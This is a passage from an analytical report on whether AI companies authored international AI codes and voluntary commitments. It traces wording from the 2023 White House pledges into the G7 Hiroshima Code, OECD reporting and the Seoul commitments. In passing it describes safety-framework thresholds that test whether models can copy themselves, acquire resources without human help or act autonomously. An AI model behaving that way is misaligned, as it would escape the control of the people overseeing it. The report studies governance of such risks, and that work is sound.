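# Industry authorship of international AI codes of conduct and voluntary commitments

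## The documents, the companies and the meaning of capture

Since 2023 governments have published several international texts on how developers of the most advanced AI models should manage risk, for example by testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, guarding it against theft and telling the public what it can and cannot do. Most of the texts consist of voluntary commitments, which are public promises to one or more governments that carry no legal penalty if broken, and none is a treaty. Much of their content began as practices or pledges of the companies they address. One interpretation is regulatory capture, meaning that the industry wrote its own rules. Another is that officials had little else to start from, because few people outside the companies had tried to manage these risks.

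Four documents matter most.

| Date | Text | Issuer | Whom it addresses | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House voluntary AI commitments | The Biden administration, jointly with the companies | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Voluntary, until regulation covers the same issues |
| October 2023 | Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct ("Hiroshima Code") | The G7 governments | Any organization developing the most advanced AI systems | Voluntary guidance |
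| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments ("Seoul commitments") | The UK and South Korean governments, jointly with the companies | 16 companies at first, more by February 2025 | Voluntary |
| July 2025 | EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | The European Commission, from a text by 13 independent experts | Companies that put general-purpose AI models on the EU market | Voluntary to sign, but an accepted way to show compliance with binding law |

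The White House commitments are American, but they belong in the table because the administration meant to take the idea abroad. In the preamble to *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023), republished by the policy tracker Digital Watch, the administration promised to work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct". It also described the pledges as only a first step towards binding obligations. The companies made eight promises. They agreed to have their own staff and outsiders red-team their models (attack them to find weaknesses) and to protect the weights of unreleased models (the learned numbers needed to run a copy). They also agreed to share information about risks, reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated audio and images, and publish reports on what their models can do. The last two promises concern research on social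 risks and the use of AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* sets out eleven actions and has no list of signatories. Companies may endorse it, and so may universities, public bodies and civil society groups. The G7 governments describe it as a "living document" for organizations to follow while governments develop more lasting rules.

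The promises became more specific in Seoul. Companies agreed to publish a document on how they would handle severe risks, and to do so before the next AI summit, in France in early 2025. The UK government published the list of signatories on 21 May 2024 and added companies until 7 February 2025.

The EU code is a voluntary document that providers may follow to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Under the Act, a provider is a company that puts an AI model on the EU market under its own name. Over 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers, gave input to the 13 experts, according to the European Commission's press release, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models. A third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to the few whose models are advanced enough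 to count as a "systemic risk" under the Act. On its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission offers signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than other routes to compliance. By September 2026 the page listed 21 companies, plus xAI, which had signed only the safety and security chapter. Providers that don't sign must still comply with the Act, and xAI must show by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright.

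Governments have kept using voluntary commitments. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a new accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan built on independent audits and internal controls. In early December, several leading developers also accepted ten "Dumfries House Principles" after a meeting with King Charles III. A British nonprofit, the Ditchley Foundation, drafted those principles, according to *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse).

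### Frontier developers, safety frameworks and thresholds

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "General-purpose" means that one model can write, program, analyse images and do much else. The companies that qualify change as the technology advances, and the four texts define the frontier differently. The White House commitments that mention particular models apply only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so they did not cover products the companies were already selling. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* calls this explicit focus on the frontier notable. The Seoul signatories used a wider definition, covering models that "match or exceed" the abilities of the most advanced ones, which would include a newcomer's model that only equalled the market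 leader's.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous, how it tests for them and what it does when they appear. The best-known kind is the responsible scaling policy, a name that comes from the AI company Anthropic. Safety frameworks are built around thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which the framework requires extra protection or a halt.

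In a hypothetical example, a company tests each new model before release by asking fifty volunteers without laboratory training to plan the production of a dangerous toxin. Half use the model and half use only a web search. If the group with the model produces at least twice as many workable plans, the model has crossed the threshold. The company must then withhold the model until its filters stop 99 in 100 such requests and its engineers have moved the weights to a more secure system.

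In that example, the company chose the task, the volunteers, the factor of two and the pass mark. A government that copies such a framework into a code also copies those choices, unless someone revisits them. It can instead adopt the structure and let each company set the numbers, which is roughly what happened in Seoul. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, as reproduced by the policy archive AGORA, each signatory sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" that include its home government "as appropriate". The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep its risk below the threshold. This is a strong promise, but how much it restricts a company depends on where that company sets its thresholds.

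### Telling capture from standardization

Standardization is the spread of one shared description of good practice, so that companies run comparable tests and outsiders can compare the results. It usually starts from someone's existing practice. A description becomes a reference text when later laws, contracts or codes cite or copy it as the accepted one. One would therefore expect to find a company's methods in an international code under ordinary standardization as well as under capture.

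Capture occurs when an industry steers a rule away from the public interest and towards its own. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) gives the fullest account of how to prove it. Carpenter and Moss want anyone who alleges capture to state a model of the public interest that others could refute, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry, and show that the industry acted with intent and plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. They do not accept benefit to the industry as sufficient proof, because a company can gain from a rule by coincidence, by an official's mistake or as a by-product of a rule that serves everyone. They concede that requiring proof of intent will exclude some real cases, but they accept this because they think people diagnose capture far too often.

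*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to AI with a shorter test that does not make intent a separate requirement. Capture requires both a policy outcome that contravenes the public interest and industry influence that produced it, so successful lobbying for a good policy does not count. This seems the more usable standard for texts that companies and officials settled largely in private, because outsiders can sometimes link a company's request to a deleted clause but can seldom see a motive.

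Both tests are difficult to apply because, as Engstrom (2013) points out, a claim of capture presupposes some conception of the public interest and depends on a hard counterfactual question about what the policy would otherwise have been. When Wei and colleagues asked policy experts what AI regulation should achieve, they collected fourteen different goals, and only preventing harm came up in most of the interviews. In an essay for ProMarket, Carpenter proposes measuring capture against the statute, as a departure from what legislators enacted in favour of what the industry wanted. This works tolerably for the EU code, which exists to carry out the AI Act, but the other three texts carry out no statute. The nearest substitute is the issuing governments' stated aims, such as the White House's 2023 statement that companies have a duty to make products safe before introducing them to the public.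 These aims are an unreliable standard, because companies may have helped to shape them too.

Wei and colleagues sort the ways industry could influence policy into fifteen channels, from campaign donations to the friendships and shared backgrounds that make officials receptive. In January and February 2024, they then held 17 interviews with experts from government, research and civil society. Agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider, came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence through academic research in 10 and information management in 9.

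Agenda-setting and information management matter most for codes of conduct. As examples of agenda-setting, Wei and colleagues cite Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the White House commitments. One interviewee thought that such announcements in effect set the agenda for regulation. OpenAI was open about a similar hope. In *Moving AI governance forward*, the company's announcement of the White House pledges, its head of global affairs, Anna Makanju, noted that policymakers around the world were considering new laws and presented the commitments as concrete practices for that discussion. Information management is the selective sharing or withholding of facts. Companies know far more about their models than officials do, and an interviewee described firms offering chosen examples of responsible conduct that shape regulators' idea of good practice. A published safety framework can have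 the same effect, even if it is entirely sincere.

These interviews provide evidence about channels of influence but rather weak evidence about results. They mainly concern US policy and predate the Seoul commitments and the EU code, and none of the experts then worked for a company developing general-purpose models. Most did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at that point. Wei and colleagues warn against declaring capture while the debate is still open, and add that self-regulation can often be beneficial.

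*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture, among them consortia that set standards without other relevant stakeholders, and reports 249 instances in 100 news articles. The researchers want policymakers to treat the situation as an emergency, but the count alone does not support that conclusion. A quarter of the articles came from a collection the team had assembled on capture. The two people who labelled each article initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100, and settled the rest by discussion. The researchers also state that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Their list is still a useful guide to where one might look for it.

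*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than universities, government bodies and civil society groups did. If companies get their way by controlling information, they probably do it outside formal public comments, perhaps in private meetings or through their control of test results.

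Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak when special interests have reduced the value of a regulation but the public is still better off with it than without it. Capture is strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement. If companies watered down a code but it still made careless developers test their models, the capture would be weak. It would be strong if the code's only effect was to persuade legislators to drop a stronger law.

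Capture and standardization can also occur together. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want their existing practices written into regulation, which spares them new spending and forces competitors to match them. Companies with weaker practices improve, which is the purpose of a standard, but the leading companies have set that standard at the level they had already reached. Most interviewees feared that rules would be too weak. Only three mentioned competition, although the older theory of capture would predict rules so heavy that they shut newcomers out.

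### Four questions for the evidence

Most of the available evidence on the four texts bears on one of these questions:

1. Who supplied the text?
2. Did it ask for anything new?
3. Which options disappeared?
4. Who can change it later?

Shared phrases, dates and lists of drafters can establish who supplied the text, sometimes down to the sentence. This evidence shows influence but not whether the influence did harm, because a company's sentence may be the best one available.

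Additionality is the difference between what a commitment demands and what its signatories were already doing or would have done anyway. It is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a company would have done without the commitment. A text with low additionality can still be useful. In its press release on the Seoul commitments, the UK government asked companies to publish safety frameworks "where they have not done so already", so the same promise required no new work from some signatories and a good deal from others. A public promise may also make it more awkward for a company to abandon a practice it already has.

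Options dropped during drafting provide the closest evidence for Engstrom's counterfactual. An early draft shows what a code might have contained, and if a requirement disappeared after companies objected to it, there is both a shift and a possible cause. A deletion can still be an improvement, since some proposals are unworkable and companies are well placed to know which. So it matters who asked for the change, what reason they gave and whether anyone without a stake in the outcome agreed. Agenda-setting would mostly work by keeping options out of drafts altogether, which leaves less evidence.

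Control over later changes matters because companies write their own safety frameworks and can rewrite them. The G7 governments promised to review the Hiroshima Code "as necessary", in consultation with stakeholders, but set no date. The Seoul signatories reserved the right to let their approaches "evolve" if they explain the changes publicly. Each company sets its thresholds in its own framework, so it can loosen its commitments by raising a threshold, without changing the wording it agreed with governments.

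## From White House pledges to the G7 code of conduct

The Biden administration announced the company pledges on 21 July 2023. By the end of October, much of their wording was in the code of conduct of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies whose meetings the EU also attends. American officials had promised this transfer and later took credit for it. The shared sentences leave little doubt that it happened, but it is much harder to find out who first wrote them.

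### How the administration obtained the pledges

Few details of the negotiations are public. In *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, a report for the Associated Press, O'Brien and Miller (2023) write that several technology executives went to the White House in May 2023 to speak with President Biden, Vice President Harris and other officials. They present the administration as the broker of the deal. Officials told reporters that they had already consulted a number of other countries about the pledges.

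Civil rights and union leaders had separate listening sessions on how AI affects their work, according to Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023). In the same article, Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, agreed that companies should join the discussion but objected to their leading it. Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, expected established firms to benefit from rules that newcomers had no say in. In September eight more companies accepted the pledges that the first seven had made, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023): Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability.

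The full text of the pledges, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains very little about what the companies were doing before they signed. It explicitly mentions only one existing practice, bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws. A company can keep the fourth commitment by adding its AI systems to its existing bounty programme. The commitment on model weights also relies on existing practice, but less explicitly. Companies promised to watch for insider threats to unreleased weights with a programme "consistent with" the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets, so each firm's own practices set the standard. The companies already had a commercial reason to guard those weights.

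Work on another promise had probably begun before the announcement. The companies agreed to set up or join a forum for sharing safety standards. Ee and O'Brien point out that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched one, the Frontier Model Forum, five days later, and that is very little time to create an industry body. But the government also had a role. At its encouragement, Google, OpenAI and some of the others agreed to let hackers test their systems at the DEF CON convention that August.

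The commitments do not cover the issues on which the companies disagreed. Meta had released the weights of some of its most advanced models for anyone to download, while most of the others were more reluctant. Ee and O'Brien found nothing in the text on how a company should decide whether to release weights or how the results of red-teaming should affect a launch. One would expect roughly this from a document that all seven companies had to accept.

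### The plan to take them abroad

The idea of an international voluntary code predates the White House pledges, and one of its main promoters was Margrethe Vestager, then an executive vice president of the European Commission. At a ministerial meeting of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council in Luleå, Sweden, at the end of May 2023, she proposed a code that companies would sign voluntarily, because the EU's AI Act would take two or three more years to have any effect "in the best possible case". She promised a draft within weeks, with input from industry, and hoped that the G7 and partners such as India and Indonesia would back it, as reported in Science|Business' *EU and US hatch transatlantic plan to rein in ChatGPT* (2023). Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, supported the idea on similar grounds.

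The heads of two of the companies also spoke. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that effective regulation would first need "some kind of standards or evaluation". Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wanted the EU, the US, the G7 and other countries to set up such standards voluntarily, since "then we'll all move faster". Smith's remark shows that Microsoft wanted an international voluntary arrangement, but not that it asked for these particular pledges to go into one, because they were not announced until seven weeks later. In July, Smith also backed licensing for highly capable models, which went beyond the pledges and is not in the G7 code.

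Within days of the July announcement, Blinken and Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, wrote in *To shape the future of AI, we must act quickly* that the US would work through the Hiroshima Process to "expand and internationalise these commitments". G7 leaders had started the process, a set of talks on generative AI, at their May summit under Japan's presidency.

On 7 September the digital ministers of the G7 (2023) published ten possible principles for developers. Eight correspond to the eight White House commitments, and the other two concern risk management policies and technical standards. The ministers said they would continue to consider intellectual property and data protection, and the October code has an eleventh action on those subjects. In May 2024 the State Department's *United States International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy* recorded the plan as complete, stating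 that the US had "internationalized and expanded on the voluntary commitments" through the G7.

### The two texts side by side

The State Department was describing its own success, so the documents are better evidence. The table compares the commitments with the actions in the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*.

| White House commitment | Hiroshima action | What the G7 changed |
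|---|---|---|
| 1. Internal and external red-teaming | 1. Identify, evaluate and mitigate risks | Kept and extended the list of risks; made red-teaming one example of testing |
| 2. Share information about risks | 4. Share information and report incidents | Added incidents; turned the promise to create or join a forum into a "should" |
| 3. Protect unreleased weights | 6. Invest in robust security controls | Kept the wording on insider threats; added physical security, servers and datasets |
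| 4. Reward outsiders who find flaws | 2. Find and fix vulnerabilities after deployment | Added monitoring for misuse; made bounties something to "consider" |
| 5. Watermark AI-generated audio and images, or record their origin | 7. Authenticate content and record its origin | Extended to AI-generated content in general, but only "where technically feasible" |
| 6. Report capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | 3. Report capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | Added risks to human rights; left out an exception for test results too dangerous to publish |
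| 7. Research on societal risks | 8. Research on societal, safety and security risks | Added disinformation, democratic values and environmental effects |
| 8. Use AI on society's greatest challenges | 9. Use AI on the world's greatest challenges | Added education and the UN's development goals |
| No separate commitment | 5. Adopt and disclose risk management policies | New, though companies had promised to disclose their safety procedures |
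| No separate commitment | 10. Develop and adopt international technical standards | Largely new; the pledges mention standards for testing and watermarking |
| None | 11. Protect personal data and intellectual property, and manage data quality | New |

The copying is very close on security, where both texts contain the same 20 consecutive words about detecting insider threats, including the comparison with trade secrets. Under both texts' labelling provisions, companies should provide data that identifies the model or service that created an image but need not identify the user.

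Several of the governments' additions protect people outside the companies. In the White House text, "intellectual property" refers only to the companies' own weights and secrets. The G7 extended it to copyright-protected content, much of which belongs to the people whose work trains the models, and added safeguards for personal data. However, organizations are only "encouraged" to put appropriate safeguards in place. The code also states that organizations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that undermine democratic values or pose substantial risks to safety and human rights, a prohibition with no equivalent in the pledges. The G7 gave no test for deciding when a risk is substantial.

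The most important weakening, from a promise to a request, affects every row of the table. In July, seven named companies made the pledges, and Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, told reporters that the administration would use "every lever" it had to enforce them, while conceding that it needed legislation. In October, the G7 governments called on unnamed organizations to do similar things, without signatures or a means of enforcement. The code is broader in one respect, because it covers systems already in use, which the pledges about particular models left out.

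### The red-teaming clause

The first White House commitment is to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". The first Hiroshima action is to "identify, evaluate, and mitigate risks across the AI lifecycle", using a combination of methods "such as red-teaming". A company could therefore follow the G7 text without red-teaming if it tested in other ways. But the G7 also asked companies to mitigate the risks they found, which the first White House commitment did not require.

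The companies had promised to draw on "independent domain experts" for all major public releases of the models covered, and the G7 also asked for "independent external testing measures". The G7 code is stricter about timing, since it recommends testing at "several checkpoints throughout the AI lifecycle", and before deployment in particular. It is vaguer about which products need outside testers, because it has no equivalent of "all major public releases".

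In the White House pledges, the companies promised to "give significant attention" to five dangers. The G7 code lengthens the list to seven but drops "significant" and adds a qualifier, so that organizations "commit to devote attention" to the dangers "as appropriate".

The five original dangers appear in the same order. "Bio, chemical, and radiological risks" became "Chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear risks", with a new reference to non-state actors. Both texts then describe how AI could "lower barriers to entry" for making or using weapons. The White House version lists weapons "development, design, acquisition, or use". The Hiroshima version has the same list without the comma after "design", which looks like a copying error.

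In the next item, "Cyber capabilities" became "Offensive cyber capabilities", and "aid" became "enable". The 27 words that follow are identical in both texts and include a concession to developers that such capabilities could have "useful defensive applications" and "might be appropriate to include in a system".

The G7 made larger changes to the other three. It put tool use under health and safety and added interference with critical infrastructure. It expanded the item on models that copy themselves to include models that train other models, and the item on bias to include breaches of privacy and data protection law. The G7 also added two new dangers: threats to democratic values and human rights, for example through disinformation, and events that set off a chain reaction across a city, a field of activity or a community.

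In the last part of the clause, on research, the companies had committed themselves to "advancing ongoing research in AI safety". Under the G7 version, "Organizations making these commitments" should "endeavor to advance research and investment" in safety and several related subjects. The phrase "making these commitments" makes sense in a signed pledge but is out of place in a code that nobody signs. Together with the comma and the 27 words, it makes it very likely that the drafters had the White House text in front of them.

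### Other sources of the code

*OECD Launches Voluntary Reporting Framework on AI Risk Management Practices* (2025), an Inside Global Tech article by lawyers at Covington, gives a different account of the code's origins. It says the G7 nations drafted the code with input from companies, academics, civil society and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. It traces the code's themes to the OECD AI Principles, which governments adopted in 2019. The G7 also describes the code as building on those principles.

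This account is correct about part of the text. The first action's request that developers make datasets, processes and decisions traceable closely follows a sentence in the 2019 principles. So does the aim that systems should not pose "unreasonable risks" at any point in their "entire lifecycle". In the summer of 2023, the OECD also compiled a report for the G7 on members' concerns about generative AI, including disinformation, intellectual property and privacy. All three are prominent in the governments' additions.

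The code's vocabulary shows European influence. The phrase "placement on the market," which comes from EU product law, appears repeatedly in the code but never in the pledges. Japan led the process, though nothing in the public documents connects a particular sentence to Japanese drafters.

The OECD principles are too general to explain the rest, since they contain nothing about bug bounties, insider threats to model weights or models that copy themselves. Most likely, the White House commitments supplied the framework for eight actions and much of the practical detail, while the other governments and the OECD supplied the language on rights, the whole-lifecycle approach and most of the remaining three actions. But the administration consulted other countries before July, so an ally could have suggested some of the wording that now looks American.

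Authorship can't be traced back any further than July 2023. The public accounts of the talks include no drafts or minutes, so either a company's lawyer or a government official could plausibly have written the sentence about useful offensive cyber capabilities. The record has a similar gap between the ministers' ten principles in September and the finished code in October. The ministers planned to seek the views of industry, academia and civil society, but the published texts do not identify who responded or what they asked for. On this evidence, a government put text that the companies had accepted into an international code because it wanted it there. The companies therefore influenced the wording, but the additions on copyright, personal data and mitigation make the code a poor example of an industry dictating terms.

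### Reporting to the OECD

The G7 had promised tools to monitor the use of the code, and in March 2024 its ministers gave the job to the OECD. Officials drafted a questionnaire with help from businesses, academics and civil society, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). Between July and September 2024, 20 organisations in ten countries tested it. They included developers, start-ups, universities and auditing firms, but the overview does not name them. The OECD's launch announcement of February 2025, reprinted by IEU Monitoring (2025), credits some of the largest developers with an "instrumental" role in the pilot. It also names 13 companies that had pledged to report, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The two groups probably overlapped, but a pledge to report does not show that a company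 took part in the pilot.

The first questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has seven sections, from risk identification to the use of AI for the public good. Companies had to say how they test a model before it leaves development, whether outside experts help to assess risks and how they protect copyrighted content. The White House wording also appears in a question about whether the organisation has "an insider threat detection program". On the most severe risks, the OECD asked each organisation how it defines "unreasonable risks", which left the definition to the company.

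The OECD received 25 reports in the first round, which ran through 2025, and had published another 35 in the second by the end of November 2026. Six of the 15 companies that had signed the White House commitments reported in 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. In 2026 Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce and apparently Google reported again, and Cohere reported for the first time. Meta and Inflection, two of the original seven signatories, have never reported, and neither has xAI. Many of the other participants are far from the frontier of AI development, including a Korean preparatory school that reported in both years. Ten of the 2026 reports came from France, which held the G7 presidency that year and had produced none in the first round.

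Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff confirm that an organisation comes from an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they do not check whether its answers are true. The OECD may remove an organisation that has acted inconsistently with its report, but it would mostly depend on outsiders to notice the inconsistency. It may also remove one that goes more than a year without reporting. Amazon's only report appeared on 31 October 2025, so Amazon had exceeded that limit by the end of November 2026, when the OECD was still displaying the report. Amazon and the French developer Mistral were among more than 50 organisations that had pledged in May to complete the new version, according to the OECD (2026), but neither had a report on the list six months later.

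*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers from the Brookings Institution, the Center for Democracy and Technology and elsewhere, is the most thorough outside assessment. The researchers read 24 first-round reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of the framework's designers and users. Most answers were general and hard to verify. Companies described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or other results, and seldom distinguished what they already did from what they planned. These weaknesses were partly due to the questions, many of which in effect asked only whether an organisation did something, not how. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that advised on the framework had submitted a report.

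Large developers with plenty to report did not always include it in their answers. Some relied on links to documents they had published elsewhere and could change at any time. Bogen and colleagues counted 60 pages in Microsoft's report, 30 in OpenAI's, 28 in Google's and 10 in Anthropic's. The Korean school's had 14. Length is a crude measure, but the formats differed so much that comparing two companies' practices would be difficult. Some participants may have preferred reports that were hard to compare. When researchers at the University of Tokyo proposed ranking or scoring the reports, they met objections from the organisations they interviewed.

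The OECD launched a revised questionnaire in May 2026. First-round participants had suggested structured answers and drop-down menus, according to the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, and the new form has long lists of checkboxes. It is also more demanding in some respects. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* requires companies to describe the thresholds at which they consider a severe risk unreasonable, or the process they use instead, and to state who has authority to approve a launch. Companies must also say whether any national AI safety institute took part in their testing.

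The section on copyright is more favourable to developers. A company can tick "safeguards" that include a "transformative data preparation process" and training that makes "non-consumptive use" of data. Both phrases resemble the fair-use arguments that AI companies make in American courts to defend training on copyrighted work. A company can therefore report its legal defence as a protection for copyright holders, under an action that governments had added to the companies' original pledges. The form does not show who proposed those options.

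## From company safety frameworks to the Seoul commitments

None of the seven companies that made pledges at the White House in July 2023 had published a safety framework by then. Ten months later, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would each have one. A nonprofit and one developer had worked out the format, and the British government did much to spread it.

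### The first responsible scaling policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The idea came largely from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and ARC Evals, a nonprofit team later renamed METR. The team specialised in testing whether models could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help, and had already run such tests for OpenAI and Anthropic. In the policy, Anthropic (2023) thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration". It also mentioned policy proposals then emerging in the UK, the EU and the US, so governments may have influenced the format before adopting it.

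ARC Evals explained the idea to the public a week later in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (METR, 2023). A developer with such a policy stops if a model goes beyond what its current protections can handle, and lets outsiders check its compliance. In ARC Evals' main example, a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Its developer would need safeguards that stopped users from getting that help and security that prevented theft of the weights. The developer would have to withhold the model even from its own staff if it lacked the safeguards, and stop developing further models with the same ability if it lacked the security.

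ARC Evals also suggested an escape clause for a developer that thought its rivals were creating unacceptable risks. The developer could carry on, but only after trying everything else, including intensive advocacy for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

The team hoped that these policies would serve as a "testbed" for later regulation, and it expected outsiders to want higher standards than developers had set for themselves. Some readers worried that the team was offering the policies as a substitute for regulation, so on 26 October 2023 it amended its post to say that they were a first step for safety-concerned companies "rather than designed for policymakers". The next day, the British government published a paper for its AI summit that listed this kind of policy first among practices for companies to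 consider.

In its policy, for example, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It put its own models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to surviving and copying itself. Anthropic promised that before training such a model, it would have security that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to defeat. It also promised to release the model only if leading experts had tried and failed to extract dangerous help from it, and to pause training if its models outgrew its protections.

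Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. It had not defined level 4 but promised to do so before training a level 3 model. The company's board could change any of this after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of the company's governing bodies.

### The British paper

The UK held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, had asked leading developers in September to publish their safety policies before the summit, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. Anthropic mentions in *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* that it had already given its answers privately in a letter of 5 October.

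The UK government listed replies from the same seven companies that had made the White House pledges. It had asked them about nine subjects. Six came from the pledges, and the government added two, on monitoring misuse and controlling training data. The ninth was "responsible capability scaling", a slightly different name for the responsible scaling policy. The government's press release described it as something "several are already putting into action", which seems generous, since only Anthropic had published such a policy.

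On the same day, the UK government published its own account of good practice, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which it had worked on with companies, academics, research institutes and civil society groups. Its version of responsible capability scaling resembles Anthropic's in most respects, with risk assessments, thresholds, safeguards for each threshold and preparations for a pause. But the government wanted outsiders to have a larger role. It suggested that companies define thresholds through specific tests, so that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. Companies would consult governments on where to set the thresholds, and inform them when a model reached one and again before releasing it. The government also suggested external verification, for instance through independent audits.

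The government called all this a "potential menu" and did not require any of it. It thought companies "best placed to determine their applicability".

In its reply on the subject, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said it was "heartened" that the British government had advocated the approach and that it "would like to see all frontier developers adopt such policies". This is about as clear a case of agenda-setting as the public record contains, because Anthropic adopted a practice, the government recommended it to Anthropic's competitors, and Anthropic openly asked for wider adoption. Anthropic also had an ordinary competitive interest in the outcome, since a firm that has promised to pause loses less if its rivals have made the same promise.

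### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In its reply to the British request, OpenAI (2023) announced its own framework, which it called a Preparedness Framework. It said it had avoided the word "scaling" because a model's abilities can increase dramatically without much increase in scale. Part of the practice, at least for decisions about release, predates the name. OpenAI already had a joint board with Microsoft that approved the release of the most capable models and had reviewed GPT-4.

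The framework followed on 18 December 2023. OpenAI (2023) rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It would release a model only if the risk was medium or lower after safeguards, and develop it further only if the risk was high or lower. A Safety Advisory Group appointed by the company's leadership would make recommendations. The chief executive or a delegate would make the decision, which the board could overrule.

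Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement. Semafor reported in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* that the company would discuss it at the summit. The framework's thresholds were "Critical Capability Levels" in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. The British term was in wider use by then, and Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* that the company was following "the emerging approach of Responsible Capability Scaling". Google DeepMind (2024) aimed to implement the framework by early 2025, when the Seoul deadline also fell. The company may have known about the deadline in advance, although it could equally have picked the date for its own reasons.

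### The Seoul text, commitment by commitment

The Seoul commitments begin with a sentence that repeats all eight White House commitments in their original order, from red-teaming to using AI on the world's greatest challenges. Seven American companies made those commitments in July 2023, and in May 2024 companies from Canada, China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates affirmed them as "current best practices".

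The new part has eight numbered commitments under three outcomes. Five fall under the first outcome, which is that companies identify, assess and manage risks.

Under commitment I, companies assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should also consider the results of tests by independent evaluators and governments "as appropriate". No company promised to give those evaluators access. Access was already contentious because four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, citing Politico, reported that three of the four had yet to do so by late April 2024.

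Under Commitment II, each company sets out thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and monitors how close its models are to them. The signatories did not define "severe". Each company also explains how it chose its thresholds and gives specific examples of intolerable situations. The thresholds should align with international agreements that the company's home government has joined.

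In commitment III, companies promise to explain how they will choose and apply safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds, including security for unreleased weights.

In Commitment IV, companies promise to stop developing and deploying a model that reaches a threshold unless they assess that "residual risks would stay below the thresholds", meaning the risks that remain once safeguards are in place. A company could therefore release a model that was able to help with a biological weapon, as long as it judged that its filters and monitoring made that help hard enough to obtain. It must abandon the model only "in the extreme", when no safeguard would be sufficient.

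Commitment V is a promise to keep investing in all of this and to take account of emerging standards.

The second outcome, accountability, has only one commitment, number VI. Companies commit to assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to keep the first five commitments, and to keep their internal governance under review.

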